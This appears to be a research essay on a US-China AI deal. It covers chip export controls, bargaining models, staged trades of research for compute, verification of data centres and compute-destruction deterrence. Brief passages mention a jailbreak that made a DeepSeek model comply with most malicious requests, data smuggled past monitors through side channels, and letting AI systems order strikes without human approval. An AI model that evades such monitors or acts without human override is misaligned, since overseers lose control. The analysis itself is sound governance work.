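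Time is probably the biggest threat to American leverage over chips. Astral Codex Ten reports that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production and accepts that it may trail in models until then. CNAS (2025), another think tank, agrees that Chinese investment could eventually create a supply chain outside American control. On the Chinese estimate, the leverage would still be useful in 2029, when Plan A's president makes the deal, but might be gone by 2040, when the scenario reaches superintelligence. A deal that relied throughout on the threat to withhold chips would weaken every year.

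### The case for keeping the lead

Anthropic gives the fullest argument against conceding any compute. Its paper describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects AI to be transforming the world. In the first, the US has closed the loopholes for smuggling, foreign data centres and chip-making machines, and has reduced distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing.

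In the second version, the US has left the loopholes open or loosened the rules. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy, military and hacking operations. Huawei and Alibaba fill data centres abroad with older Chinese chips, which they can spare because American chips are meeting demand in China.

The central claim is that compute advantages compound, because labs use chips to find better algorithms and to build models that help with further research. By this reasoning, selling chips to China now would narrow the gap in both computing power and algorithms. Anthropic also argues that a close race would push labs in both countries to release models without enough testing, and that Chinese labs are already less careful. In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. When the US government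 tested models using a common method for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has a commercial interest in the policy it recommends. Its argument about compounding is still plausible. Parrack's estimate of how much extra compute speeds up research supports it, although the speedup is smaller than the compute advantage. The safety argument is weaker, because a long lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to slow down, and in Anthropic's good scenario the American lead keeps growing.

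Anthropic supports safety talks with China and thinks they will go best if the US is far ahead. This is only partly right, because a bigger lead would make Beijing more eager for a deal that enforced parity between the two countries, but would give Washington less reason to offer one.

### The case that controls have backfired

Critics reply that China has learned to do without American chips because of the controls. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* accepts that the controls have slowed China down, but argues that they have also pushed its researchers to use chips more efficiently and are "only postponing the inevitable", a world in which China has very powerful AI. A supporter of the controls may want only a delay. A delay until 2035 is nearly as good as a permanent lead if the decisive period comes in the next few years, but if it comes later, the US will have used up its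 leverage without getting anything in return.

The claim that export controls drove China's push for chip self-reliance is harder to judge. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its major domestic chip programmes years before 2022, so the controls can't have caused the policy, though they may well have made it more urgent. Beijing restricted H200 imports even after Washington had agreed to allow the sales, so relaxing the controls did not reverse the policy. A concession that might have kept China dependent on Nvidia in 2021 no longer does so.

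Controls also burden the US and its partners. A 2024 New York Federal Reserve study, cited in Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, found that they impose significant costs on the American companies whose technology they are meant to protect. The November rule extends the burden to customers in five more countries, some of whom may start looking for other suppliers.

The controls also affect how each side interprets the other's offers. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a widespread view in Washington that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence wins. If Chinese leaders believe the controls exist to secure that victory, they will expect any relief to be temporary, and the reversals of 2025 gave them further reason to expect this. They also saw Washington allow H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue, so they may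 doubt that it needs inspections in return for allowing sales of the next chip.

### Matching concessions to the two exchanges

If the US opens its research so that China will accept a lasting American lead in compute, the natural compute term is a ratio between the two countries' compute, with the US supplying enough memory or finished chips for China to keep its share. Advanced chip-making machines don't belong in this deal, because they would eventually let China outgrow the ratio. Beijing's rejection of H200 chips, which would have left it dependent on an American company, is mildly encouraging for such a deal, because published algorithms can't be cut off and don't compete with Huawei. China might therefore accept research more readily than an equally useful shipment of chips, provided the ratio did not look like a permanent ceiling.

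If China opens its research and data centres in return for more compute, the US can start by renting it capacity and license more after each month in which the checks go well. Annual chip quotas could follow. It would be better to tie them to inspections than to a share of Nvidia's revenue, which doesn't show Americans how China uses the chips. Beijing will probably ask for machines instead, since it has seen how quickly licences are granted and withdrawn. The US could offer memory as a compromise.

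An equal cap on research compute would fit this second exchange well, because the inspectors would already be in the data centres. If the American government wanted to slow AI research anyway, it would also give up much less by accepting the cap than the effect on the research gap suggests. The same is true of a promise to build more slowly. A government that wanted to race would lose about as much from either concession as from selling China the chips.

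## How to tell whether any deal suits both sides

A deal is within the bargaining range if it leaves both governments better off than they would be without one. Without a deal, the US would mostly be in a race that it is leading, while China would be behind in that race but have a growing chip industry.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) applies this reasoning to war. Suppose two states have $100 to divide. Either can start a war, which would cost each side $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Such splits exist because fighting would waste $40 that the two states could share. In an AI race, the equivalent waste is the extra risk of a catastrophe that ruins both.

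A concession on research or chips can help the side that receives it more than it hurts the side that makes it, whereas when two sides divide money, one side's gain equals the other's loss. Suppose that opening US research would hurt the US by 4 points and help China by 6, while Chinese acceptance of inspectors and a cap would hurt China by 3 points and help the US by 5. Neither country would make its concession alone, but if both do, the US gains 1 point and China gains 3.

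The two governments probably value some concessions differently. Published research doesn't compete with Huawei as the H200 does, and an American government that already wants to slow down would give up little by accepting a cap. But an official who cares only about relative power counts every Chinese gain as an American loss. To that official, combining research and chips adds nothing, and the only reason to make a deal is to lower the risk of catastrophe.

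### Why rivals miss deals that would help both

Why do states fight if a better alternative nearly always exists? Fearon finds two explanations convincing. One is the commitment problem, in which a side would later gain by breaking the deal. The other is that each side knows things the other doesn't and has reason to lie about them. In the $100 example, if both states are sure they would win, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy both. They could compare evidence, but each wants a bigger share, so each exaggerates its strength and doubts the other's claims.

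Russia and Japan went to war in 1904 partly for this reason. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians would not have believed a boast, and revealing its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

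AI secrets, too, are hard to prove without giving them away. An American lab could prove that it has a better training method by showing it to Chinese officials, who would then have the method. Beijing could reveal a hidden stock of chips, but Washington would probably respond by tightening its controls. Giving something up is more convincing than making a statement, so Beijing's refusal of chips that would have increased its compute by about a third is better evidence of its confidence in Huawei than a statement would be.

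In theory, two rational governments with the same information should agree on each side's odds of victory. Fearon accepts that real leaders may reason differently about a complicated world, and says he knows of no clear case in which leaders became less confident of winning because an opponent refused to back down. *War Is in the Error Term*, a later reply, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. So a negotiator can use the theory to find out whether a deal is possible, but not to predict whether particular talks will succeed.

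### A worked example

Let x be the American share of the long-run economic and strategic benefits of advanced AI under a deal, and 1 − x the Chinese share. Racing carries a risk r of catastrophe, and a deal carries a smaller risk d. The winner of a race gets all the benefits, worth 1, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Each country has its own estimate, w, of its chance of winning if no catastrophe happens.

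The US should accept if x(1 − d) is at least its own w(1 − r). China should accept if (1 − x)(1 − d) is at least its own w(1 − r).

Suppose r is 0.20, d is 0.05, and both countries agree that the US has a 0.75 chance of winning and China 0.25. Racing is worth 0.75 × 0.80, or 0.60, to the US, so x must be at least 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63. Racing is worth 0.20 to China, which therefore needs a share of at least 0.21, so x can be at most 0.79. The US would rather race than accept an equal split.

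The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

| Beliefs | Lowest x the US accepts | Highest x China accepts | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed odds, r = 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.79 | Yes |
| US believes its odds are 0.9, China believes its own are 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.66 | No |
| Only the US thinks racing is no riskier than a deal | 0.75 | 0.79 | Barely |
| Only China thinks so | 0.63 | 0.75 | Yes |
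| Agreed odds, r = 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.76 | Barely |
| Agreed odds, r = 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.87 | Yes, easily |

Some deal suits both countries whenever their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than (1 − d) ÷ (1 − r). With the original risks this limit is 1.19, so the two estimates can be too high by a combined 19 percentage points. The optimistic estimates in the second row add up to 1.3, which is above the limit.

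Scepticism about risk narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, and it does so more when it comes from the country that expects to win. The range shrinks by three-quarters if Washington thinks racing is no riskier than a deal, but by only a quarter if Beijing alone thinks so. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, argues that China needs to be properly scared. In this model, a frightened China would settle for slightly less, but fear in America would widen the range three times as much.

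Chinese opinion on AI risk may be shifting anyway. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". But the *Qiushi* article didn't call for a slowdown, and jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies expect human-level AI but not superintelligence.

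Western estimates of r vary widely. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks pressing ahead at full speed has a 50 percent chance of ending disastrously. Lifland's estimates for Plan A imply a higher r of 0.75, with d at 0.28. On his numbers, x could lie anywhere between 0.26 and 0.91, and some deal would suit both countries even if each were certain of winning. This may be why Plan A says so little about the rate of exchange between research and chips. For someone who puts r at 0.10, the terms have to be almost exactly right.

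### What the model leaves out

The assumption that catastrophe is no worse than losing makes deals look harder to reach than they are. Most governments would rather lose to a rival than have everybody die. If catastrophe is as much worse than losing as winning is better, the original range widens to 0.47–0.95, and even the optimists in the second row can agree on an x between 0.60 and 0.82.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this point in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two states each choose to race or pause, and a state that wins the race faces a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The harm from losing control of superintelligence can exceed the benefit of winning, and if it is large enough, pausing is in each state's own interest. Two of the authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause, but anyone can check the formulas.

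The paper's formulas also show why a pause alone may not appeal to the country that is behind. With three-to-one odds in favour of the US, a winner-takes-all race and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty in the paper's charts, they imply that the US would pause alongside China if losing control were at least 0.3 times as bad as winning is good. For China the threshold is about 2.9, because racing while the US paused would raise its chance of winning from 25 percent to 60 percent. A deal that also gave China research or chips could offset some of that temptation.

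Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a similar conclusion about the leader. They assume that winning is worth one and a half times as much as an equal agreement and that racing carries a 10 percent risk of doom. On those assumptions, a state should keep to the agreement unless it thinks it has at least a 74 percent chance of winning. If America put its chances at 75 percent, it would narrowly prefer to race. They suggest that the country behind could offer concessions to change the leader's mind, whereas in Plan A the leader, America, makes most of the concessions.

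The winner-takes-all assumption exaggerates the harm from overconfidence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If the loser kept a fifth of the benefits, the optimists could barely reach a deal. They could also reach one if trading research for chips raised the combined value of the two shares from 1 to 1.1, since together they need about 1.09.

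Other omissions make a deal look easier. The model lets the countries choose any x, but control of a superintelligence might be hard to divide. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object to treating such races as bargaining over shares of a pie, because the winner might gain enormous power very suddenly. Fearon thinks states can usually get around an indivisible prize by adding money or other issues to the deal, or by taking turns. Taking turns works for a disputed island, but a country that let its rival control a superintelligence first might never get its turn. The objection is therefore serious for any deal that ends with one country in sole control, but weaker for a deal that keeps AI at a level where both can still compete.

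The model also covers only the US and China. By Forethought's figures for Plan A in 2040, the US would have 64 percent of the two countries' combined compute, just above the minimum in the worked example. But other countries would have 45 percent of the world's compute, and an American who expected to win all the world's compute by racing would take that into account. Compute is also only part of what x measures.

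Even when both governments prefer a deal, each may race because it fears that the other will. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which rivals race even though they expect to end up worse off. It argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to help because they don't change the incentives. Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Inspections could provide that confidence, but they would not help much with a government that would rather win than cooperate.

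If a deal collapsed and both countries merely returned to the race they would have run anyway, the risk of collapse would reduce the expected benefit but would not change the range of deals that suit both sides. The greater danger is that a collapse leaves one country with worse odds of winning than it had before the deal.

### How leaks, chip sales and disclosure change the odds

Each of these changes w, and therefore what both countries can demand. As a crude rule, suppose the odds of winning move in proportion to effective compute. Full disclosure of American research might multiply China's effective compute by 1.3, the middle of the range suggested earlier. The American odds would then fall from 3 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, which is a fall in probability from 0.75 to 0.70. The range would move from 0.63–0.79 to 0.59–0.75, staying just as wide but becoming better for China throughout. Importing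 600,000 H200s would have almost the same effect.

An American government that sells chips or publishes research before negotiating gives up part of its share of the gains from a deal. The H200 policy traded some of that share for a cut of Nvidia's revenue. Tighter controls increase the American share.

Leaks also shift the range towards China, but they can narrow it too, because China knows more about what it has stolen than the US does. Suppose that stolen methods raise China's real chance to 0.30, while the US, unaware of the theft, still puts its own chance at 0.75. The range is then only 0.63–0.75. If Chinese officials privately believed their chance was above about 0.44, no deal would suit both sides. The US can also make the opposite mistake. If it overestimates how much China learns from distillation, it will underestimate its own odds and accept terms it would otherwise refuse.

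Disclosure gives China better methods, but it also gives both countries a better idea of who is ahead. The second effect can matter more. If the optimists with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.4 saw each other's research and agreed on 0.70 and 0.30, the US would lose some of its advantage, but a deal would become possible. A negotiator would like both countries to learn who is ahead without giving China the methods. Letting a few officials see test results, or letting auditors inspect a guarded site, comes closer to that than publishing everything.

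### When knowing a rival's position makes a race safer

Better information makes a deal easier to find, but it can make a race more dangerous if there is no deal. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes this argument with a simple model. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The more care the winner has taken, the less likely a disaster is. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

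Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams.

| Conditions | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability varies twice as much as care can, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capability varies half as much as care can, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the danger is lowest when neither team knows either team's position, because a team that can't tell whether cutting corners would help has less reason to do it. When each team knows only its own position, weak teams take the risks, so the danger is greatest when both are weak. When positions are public, the danger comes from a close race, which was also Bostrom's worry about openness.

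In this model the more capable team always wins if both are equally careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, and call a race decisive if a small lead in performance gives a large advantage. At low decisiveness, cutting corners gives a team little advantage, and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge because teams that are far behind see no point in taking risks. Public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is high. In the main simulation, this switch happens at a decisiveness of 6, where a performance lead equal to a tenth of the full range of care gives the leader roughly a 65 percent chance of winning.

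The paper uses Cold War history to illustrate both effects. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles. The US Air Force believed America was far behind, and the country rushed to build its own. By 1961 the US had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4, so honest Soviet figures might have prevented part of that race. Sputnik had the opposite effect: the 1957 launch was public and the US was close behind, so the news started a race. These examples make the mechanism plausible, but they are too few to test it, and the authors chose them.

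Decisiveness tends to rise as a technology gets closer. When estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb still ranged from one pound to 44 tons, American, German and Soviet physicists were publishing their results. Once governments were more certain that a bomb would work, they spent more, kept more secret and took greater risks. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, and warned that hype might speed up the race. Their view is less reassuring now that serious researchers disagree about whether AI research will be fully automated next year.

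In both models, knowing a rival's position is separate from having its methods, but publishing American research would give China both, showing it how far behind it is and narrowing the gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, finds that a country that is well behind will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. By that logic, American research could make the risk worth taking for China.

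But neither model includes an agreement. If both countries have capped their research and admitted inspectors, a government that learns its rival is close has less opportunity to respond by cutting corners. The results therefore suggest that disclosure is dangerous when research is not capped, including when talks reveal a nearly level race and then fail. They support sharing positions early, while the gap is large and progress is uncertain, or at the same time as the caps are introduced.

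### How far informed people disagree

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed superintelligence with Patel (2026) in late November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could improve AI very quickly on a roughly fixed stock of chips and data, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that humans will probably lose control within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040, and he thinks it is too early to pause.

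Patel concludes that the world needs a plan in either case, and that the US should stop antagonising China if a treaty may be necessary. But the bargaining range is much wider if the chance of an early explosion is 50 percent than if it is 20 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that an early explosion of this kind would end in catastrophe half the time in a race and a tenth of the time under a deal, and that nothing else could cause a catastrophe. At 50 percent, r is 0.25 and d is 0.05, and if the countries agree on their odds of winning, x can lie between 0.59 and 0.80. At 20 percent, r is 0.10 and d is 0.02, and the range is 0.69 to 0.77. A deal could still suit both countries if their combined overconfidence were as high as about 27 percentage points at 50 percent, but only about 9 points at 20 percent.

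The two men work in the same field and can read the same papers, so their disagreement isn't due to secrets. The governments could show each other everything and still disagree as much as these two men do.

Views about timing also affect w. An American official who expects the decisive period in 2027 or 2028 will think the present lead in chips will decide the outcome, and might put the American chance at 0.9. A Chinese official who expects it around 2040 will think Huawei has time to catch up, and might put China's chance at 0.4. These beliefs made a deal impossible in the second row of the table, and either official could hold them without being boastful or badly informed.

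A disagreement about timing may be easier to bargain over than one about strength, because a deal's terms can change over time. The US could keep a large lead in compute until 2030, with China's share rising afterwards. Each government would then get its best terms in the years it thinks matter most, but China would have to trust the US to keep its promise in 2030.

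## In what order to exchange, and how to check and reverse it

A promise that China's share of compute will rise after 2030 is worth little to Beijing unless Washington will still want to keep it then. Any trade of research for chips raises the same doubt, partly because neither side can fully take back what it gives. The US could stop future chip shipments, but it couldn't recall published methods or delivered chips.

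Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains how such doubts can ruin a deal that suits both sides today. Suppose one country is strong now but expects to lose ground. To keep it from using its strength while it lasts, its rival has to promise it a good share of future benefits. Once the rival has become stronger, it may want to break that promise, and it will if the shift in power is large and quick enough. The first country foresees this, so it acts early instead of making the deal.

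In AI, the US is the strong country. If it published its research in return for a lasting lead in compute, the research would make China stronger, and China could then build more data centres than the agreed ratio allowed. If China opened its labs first in return for chips, American officials could learn what they wanted to know and then stop issuing licences.

A rising country can ease this problem by limiting its own future power. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) notes that states have abandoned weapons programmes to avoid preventive wars and created demilitarised zones to limit their ability to strike first. A cap on Chinese compute could reassure Washington in the same way, provided Americans could check it.

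### Dividing the exchange into small steps

In the earlier illustration, the US lost 4 points and China gained 6 when the US opened its research. China lost 3 points and the US gained 5 when China accepted inspectors and a cap. If the US publishes everything at once, China has its 6 points and can avoid losing 3 by turning the inspectors away.

Suppose instead that the two countries exchange a tenth of this every year, with the US going first. China can still cheat, but it would save only 0.3 points and lose the 0.3 points it would have gained in each later year. China does better by keeping the deal if the deal has more than a 50 percent chance of surviving from one year to the next. If China went first, the US would be tempted to cheat. It would save 0.4 points and lose only 0.1 a year, so the chance of survival would have to be above 80 percent for the US to do better by keeping the deal.

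With these numbers, the US should go first in each round, even though it can't take back what it hands over. It risks only 0.4 points at a time, and China has more reason to respond because it profits more from each round. The exchange should also have no agreed final round. China would have no reason to do its part in that round, so the US wouldn't start it. The round before would then become the last and fail for the same reason. The exchange can continue without a set end because labs make new discoveries and factories make new chips every year.

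Research is easy to divide into small steps if the US publishes it after a delay. If secrets account for three and a half months of China's lag, American methods older than that are mostly known in China already, and the US would lose very little by publishing them. The two governments could then shorten the delay by a month at a time. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, each month cut from the delay is worth about 9 percent of China's effective compute, or roughly 150,000 H100 equivalents at its present stock.

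A delay also makes openness partly reversible. If China broke the agreement, American labs could stop publishing, and the old gap would return in about three and a half months as they found better methods. This recovery would take twice as long if the deal had halved the pace of research. A single breakthrough that led straight to superintelligence would be an exception, because its value would not fade in time.

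The two countries could share custody of the chips by putting them in a third country, or by designing them to stop working without regular codes from both governments. Research is harder to hold jointly because anyone who has read it can use it. However, the US could deposit a sealed archive and publish its hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. The archive would open once inspectors confirmed that China had completed a step, and China could use the hash to check that nobody had swapped in worse research.

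A staged exchange might look like this:

| Stage | The US gives | China gives | What they could withdraw | What they could not undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Counting | A list of its chips and access for inspectors | The same | Access | Knowledge of each other's sites |
| 2. Monitoring | Rented compute, renewed monthly; safety tests | Monitoring devices in its data centres; safety tests | The rental and the devices | Published tests |
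| 3. Delayed openness | Older methods; a yearly quota of memory or chips | Its own older methods; a cap on research compute | Later methods, later shipments and the cap | Published methods and delivered chips |
| 4. Full openness | New methods as labs find them | New methods; an agreed compute ratio | Later methods, the ratio and any chips in shared custody | Everything already published |

Before the third stage, neither side gives up much that it can't take back, and by then each has seen whether the other admits inspectors. But if AI research is fully automated in 2027 or 2028, as Kokotajlo thinks likely, a four-year sequence will finish too late.

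### Finding the chips

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, whether they are training models or only serving customers, and what the researchers are doing.

Plan A starts with the supply of new chips. Inspectors then trace existing chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and the two governments move almost all of them to licensed sites. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team expects to find 98.5 percent. Similarly, Kokotajlo said in his July interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that he thinks about 99 percent of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres that their owners could declare. The published summary of the interview estimates that the initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that the extra cost would be maybe 0.1 to 1 percent of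 each new data centre. For a $50 billion data centre, that would be $50 million to $500 million.

Counting chips doesn't require new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres and installing cameras, if governments let them in. Chips that report their own location might later do some of this work.

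Smuggling makes a deal harder to check. Kokotajlo worries that Beijing may want to prove its good faith but not know where all the chips in China are, and that Washington would probably assume the missing ones were in a secret project. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents is about 4 percent of Stanford HAI's figure for the world's compute. If inspectors couldn't find a quarter of the smuggled chips, the missing ones would make up 1 percent of the world total. But if that total grew 2.5-fold a year for three years and smuggling stopped, all the chips smuggled so far would make up only about 0.25 percent of it.

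According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's team calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds that if so little compute could produce superintelligence in two years, the big companies could produce it in a few months, so the world would be in even greater danger without a deal. That is a good argument for a deal, but it doesn't make the secret project harmless, because the project would keep going while the big companies held back.

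### Telling training from serving

A chip looks the same whether it is training a model or answering a customer, but it exchanges different data with other chips. Machines that train a model together must keep sending each other updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full update could be a terabyte, which would take 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second. A written answer to a customer is a few kilobytes. Slow connections therefore obstruct ordinary training but hardly affect a text service, although researchers are finding ways to train with less communication.

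Inspectors could also record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would store a time-stamped hash of everything that passes through it. If inspectors later asked, the data centre's owner would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic.

The inspected country would not have to hand over its secrets. Under the design in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, it keeps the original records and gives the inspectors only signed hashes of them. The inspectors then choose a random sample of records, which the country loads into a secure facility that checks them and releases only an answer in an agreed format. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* explains that the same equipment could show whether a data centre runs only approved models.

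With random sampling, inspectors need to check only a small share of the records. If they check one record in 10,000 and a country has falsified 50,000, it has less than a 1 percent chance of escaping detection. But the sample is useful only if all the traffic goes through the recording devices. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* warns that a government might smuggle data past the devices even if inspectors had tapped every optical cable leaving the machines.

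Each country would also worry about the other's equipment. Fudan University reports that Washington's requirement to send H200s through the US for testing increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. An American monitoring device in a Chinese data centre would presumably raise the same fears. Recent designs therefore keep the monitors separate from the chips. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reported in August that specialists had mostly agreed on a minimum version of such a monitor, which would work between great powers without either trusting the other's chips.

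### Judging the research

Checking whether research is dangerous is much harder than counting chips. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which any trained expert can check against an objective standard. No similar measurement can show that an AI system will be harmful, and the methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to settle disagreements among experts.

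Kokotajlo thinks public research logs would help, because auditors who came once a month would leave a lab unwatched between visits. Auditors might also approve an experiment that looks like harmless safety research but makes a model much more capable. A rival company reading the logs might notice what the auditors missed.

Many of the tools don't exist yet. Friedman reports that the plan's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, large-scale monitoring and protection against hidden data channels as not started or not on track. The team suggests further work on *Plan A*, including equipment to convert existing data centres so they can only serve models (partly in progress) and ways to audit AI systems without exposing private information. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology should take one or two years.

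Scher and Thiergart are still hopeful, because inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. But a deal made soon would need more intrusive inspections than one made after the tools were ready. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, argues that research now could reduce both the cost of verification and the security concerns it raises.

### What inspections expose

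The more inspectors see, the more they can learn that would help their own country in a conflict. Inspections must be intrusive enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control.

Suppose a country will cheat unless inspectors have at least a 60 percent chance of catching it, but any inspection with more than a 50 percent chance would also reveal how to attack its bases. No level of inspection is then acceptable, even if both countries would be better off without an arms race. If a more discreet procedure lets inspectors reach an 80 percent chance without revealing this, anything between 60 and 80 percent will work.

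Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count, but not aircraft or armies, which would have required inspectors. Britain feared that inspections would reveal how poorly prepared it was. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because the office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was still hiding something.

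The superpowers found a way round the problem in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The US had proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. It later suggested giving inspectors access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Three periods are too few to show how often the trade-off decides the outcome, but they cover very different weapons and governments.

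Companies have secrets to protect too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. It recommends inspecting only the largest AI clusters.

Publishing research should make inspections easier to accept, because inspectors can't steal methods that are already public. That is an advantage of Plan A over a deal that keeps methods secret. But inspectors might still learn about model weights, customers' data, military projects and a building's weak points. Beijing might also have Britain's old worry. If inspectors found that China's chips were fewer or worse than Americans believed, Washington might decide it could win a race, and publishing algorithms wouldn't prevent that.

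The US won't want to publish its methods before it has counted China's chips, so the first inspections would have to happen while most methods were still secret. That should be possible, because inspectors can count chips without seeing any code. They could enter the research centres later, as the methods became public. A secure facility that released only agreed answers would work like the missile sensor. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third-party monitor that would report only whether a country was complying, though both sides would have to trust it.

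### Destroying compute if the deal fails

Inspectors can discover that a deal has failed, but they can't undo the compute growth it allowed. Forethought cites the Plan A team's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If compute grows as it does in the scenario, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

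The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with this. Each country would be able to destroy the other's new data centres. New chips would stop working unless they received codes from the rival country. The US would also build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build in one such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could seize the other's data centres, though the staff would probably wreck the chips first. Kokotajlo hopes this would be less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on either country's own territory.

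*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a related form of deterrence, in which rivals would sabotage any state that tried to dominate through AI. Under Plan A, by contrast, governments would agree in advance to make their data centres vulnerable.

Destroying the new data centres would largely reverse a compute concession. Each country would keep its pre-deal compute in storage, out of the other's reach. By Forethought's figures, destroying the new data centres in 2040 would raise the American lead in compute from 1.75:1 back to 10:1. The US would still have lost its secrets. If those secrets had made its methods 1.3 times as efficient as China's, its lead in effective compute would have been 13:1 before the deal and 10:1 afterwards.

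This is reassuring for Washington, but it weakens China's threat. If the US broke the deal, China could race at a disadvantage of 1.75 to 1, or destroy the new data centres and race at 10 to 1. Unless Beijing were very afraid of a fast intelligence explosion, it would probably leave the data centres alone. Forethought notes that the comparison with nuclear weapons is therefore misleading. Fear of retaliation, which deters nuclear attacks, would here deter a country from punishing a cheat.

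The punishment would also do enormous economic damage. Factories and robots could quickly replace the lost data centres, so Forethought thinks the two countries would have to destroy the factories and robots too, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. They would also have to act fast, because a cheating country could finish an intelligence explosion, or copy its weights and methods to safety, while the other government was still deciding what to do. Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems give the order without human approval. That would reduce the delay, but no human could then stop an order based on a false alarm.

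False alarms are a serious danger because nobody would have a clear signal that an intelligence explosion had begun. A critic of the AI Futures Project notes that radar can detect missiles in a nuclear war, whereas detecting an intelligence explosion might depend on a panel of experts, who are notorious for disagreeing. The critic adds that a country less dependent on AI might destroy everyone's compute to gain an advantage. Friedman worries that each side would be tempted to strike first in a crisis, before it lost its own data centres. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and ignores their interests.

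Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be huge and thinks this is useful, because governments should not destroy data centres over a tariff. He also concedes that governments might let a cheat go ahead if they thought the result would probably be safe. He thinks that would still be better than today's race, because regulators and the public would have had several years to study the risks. The comparison is fair if the deal has improved safety by then, but if it hasn't, the race would resume with far more compute than before.

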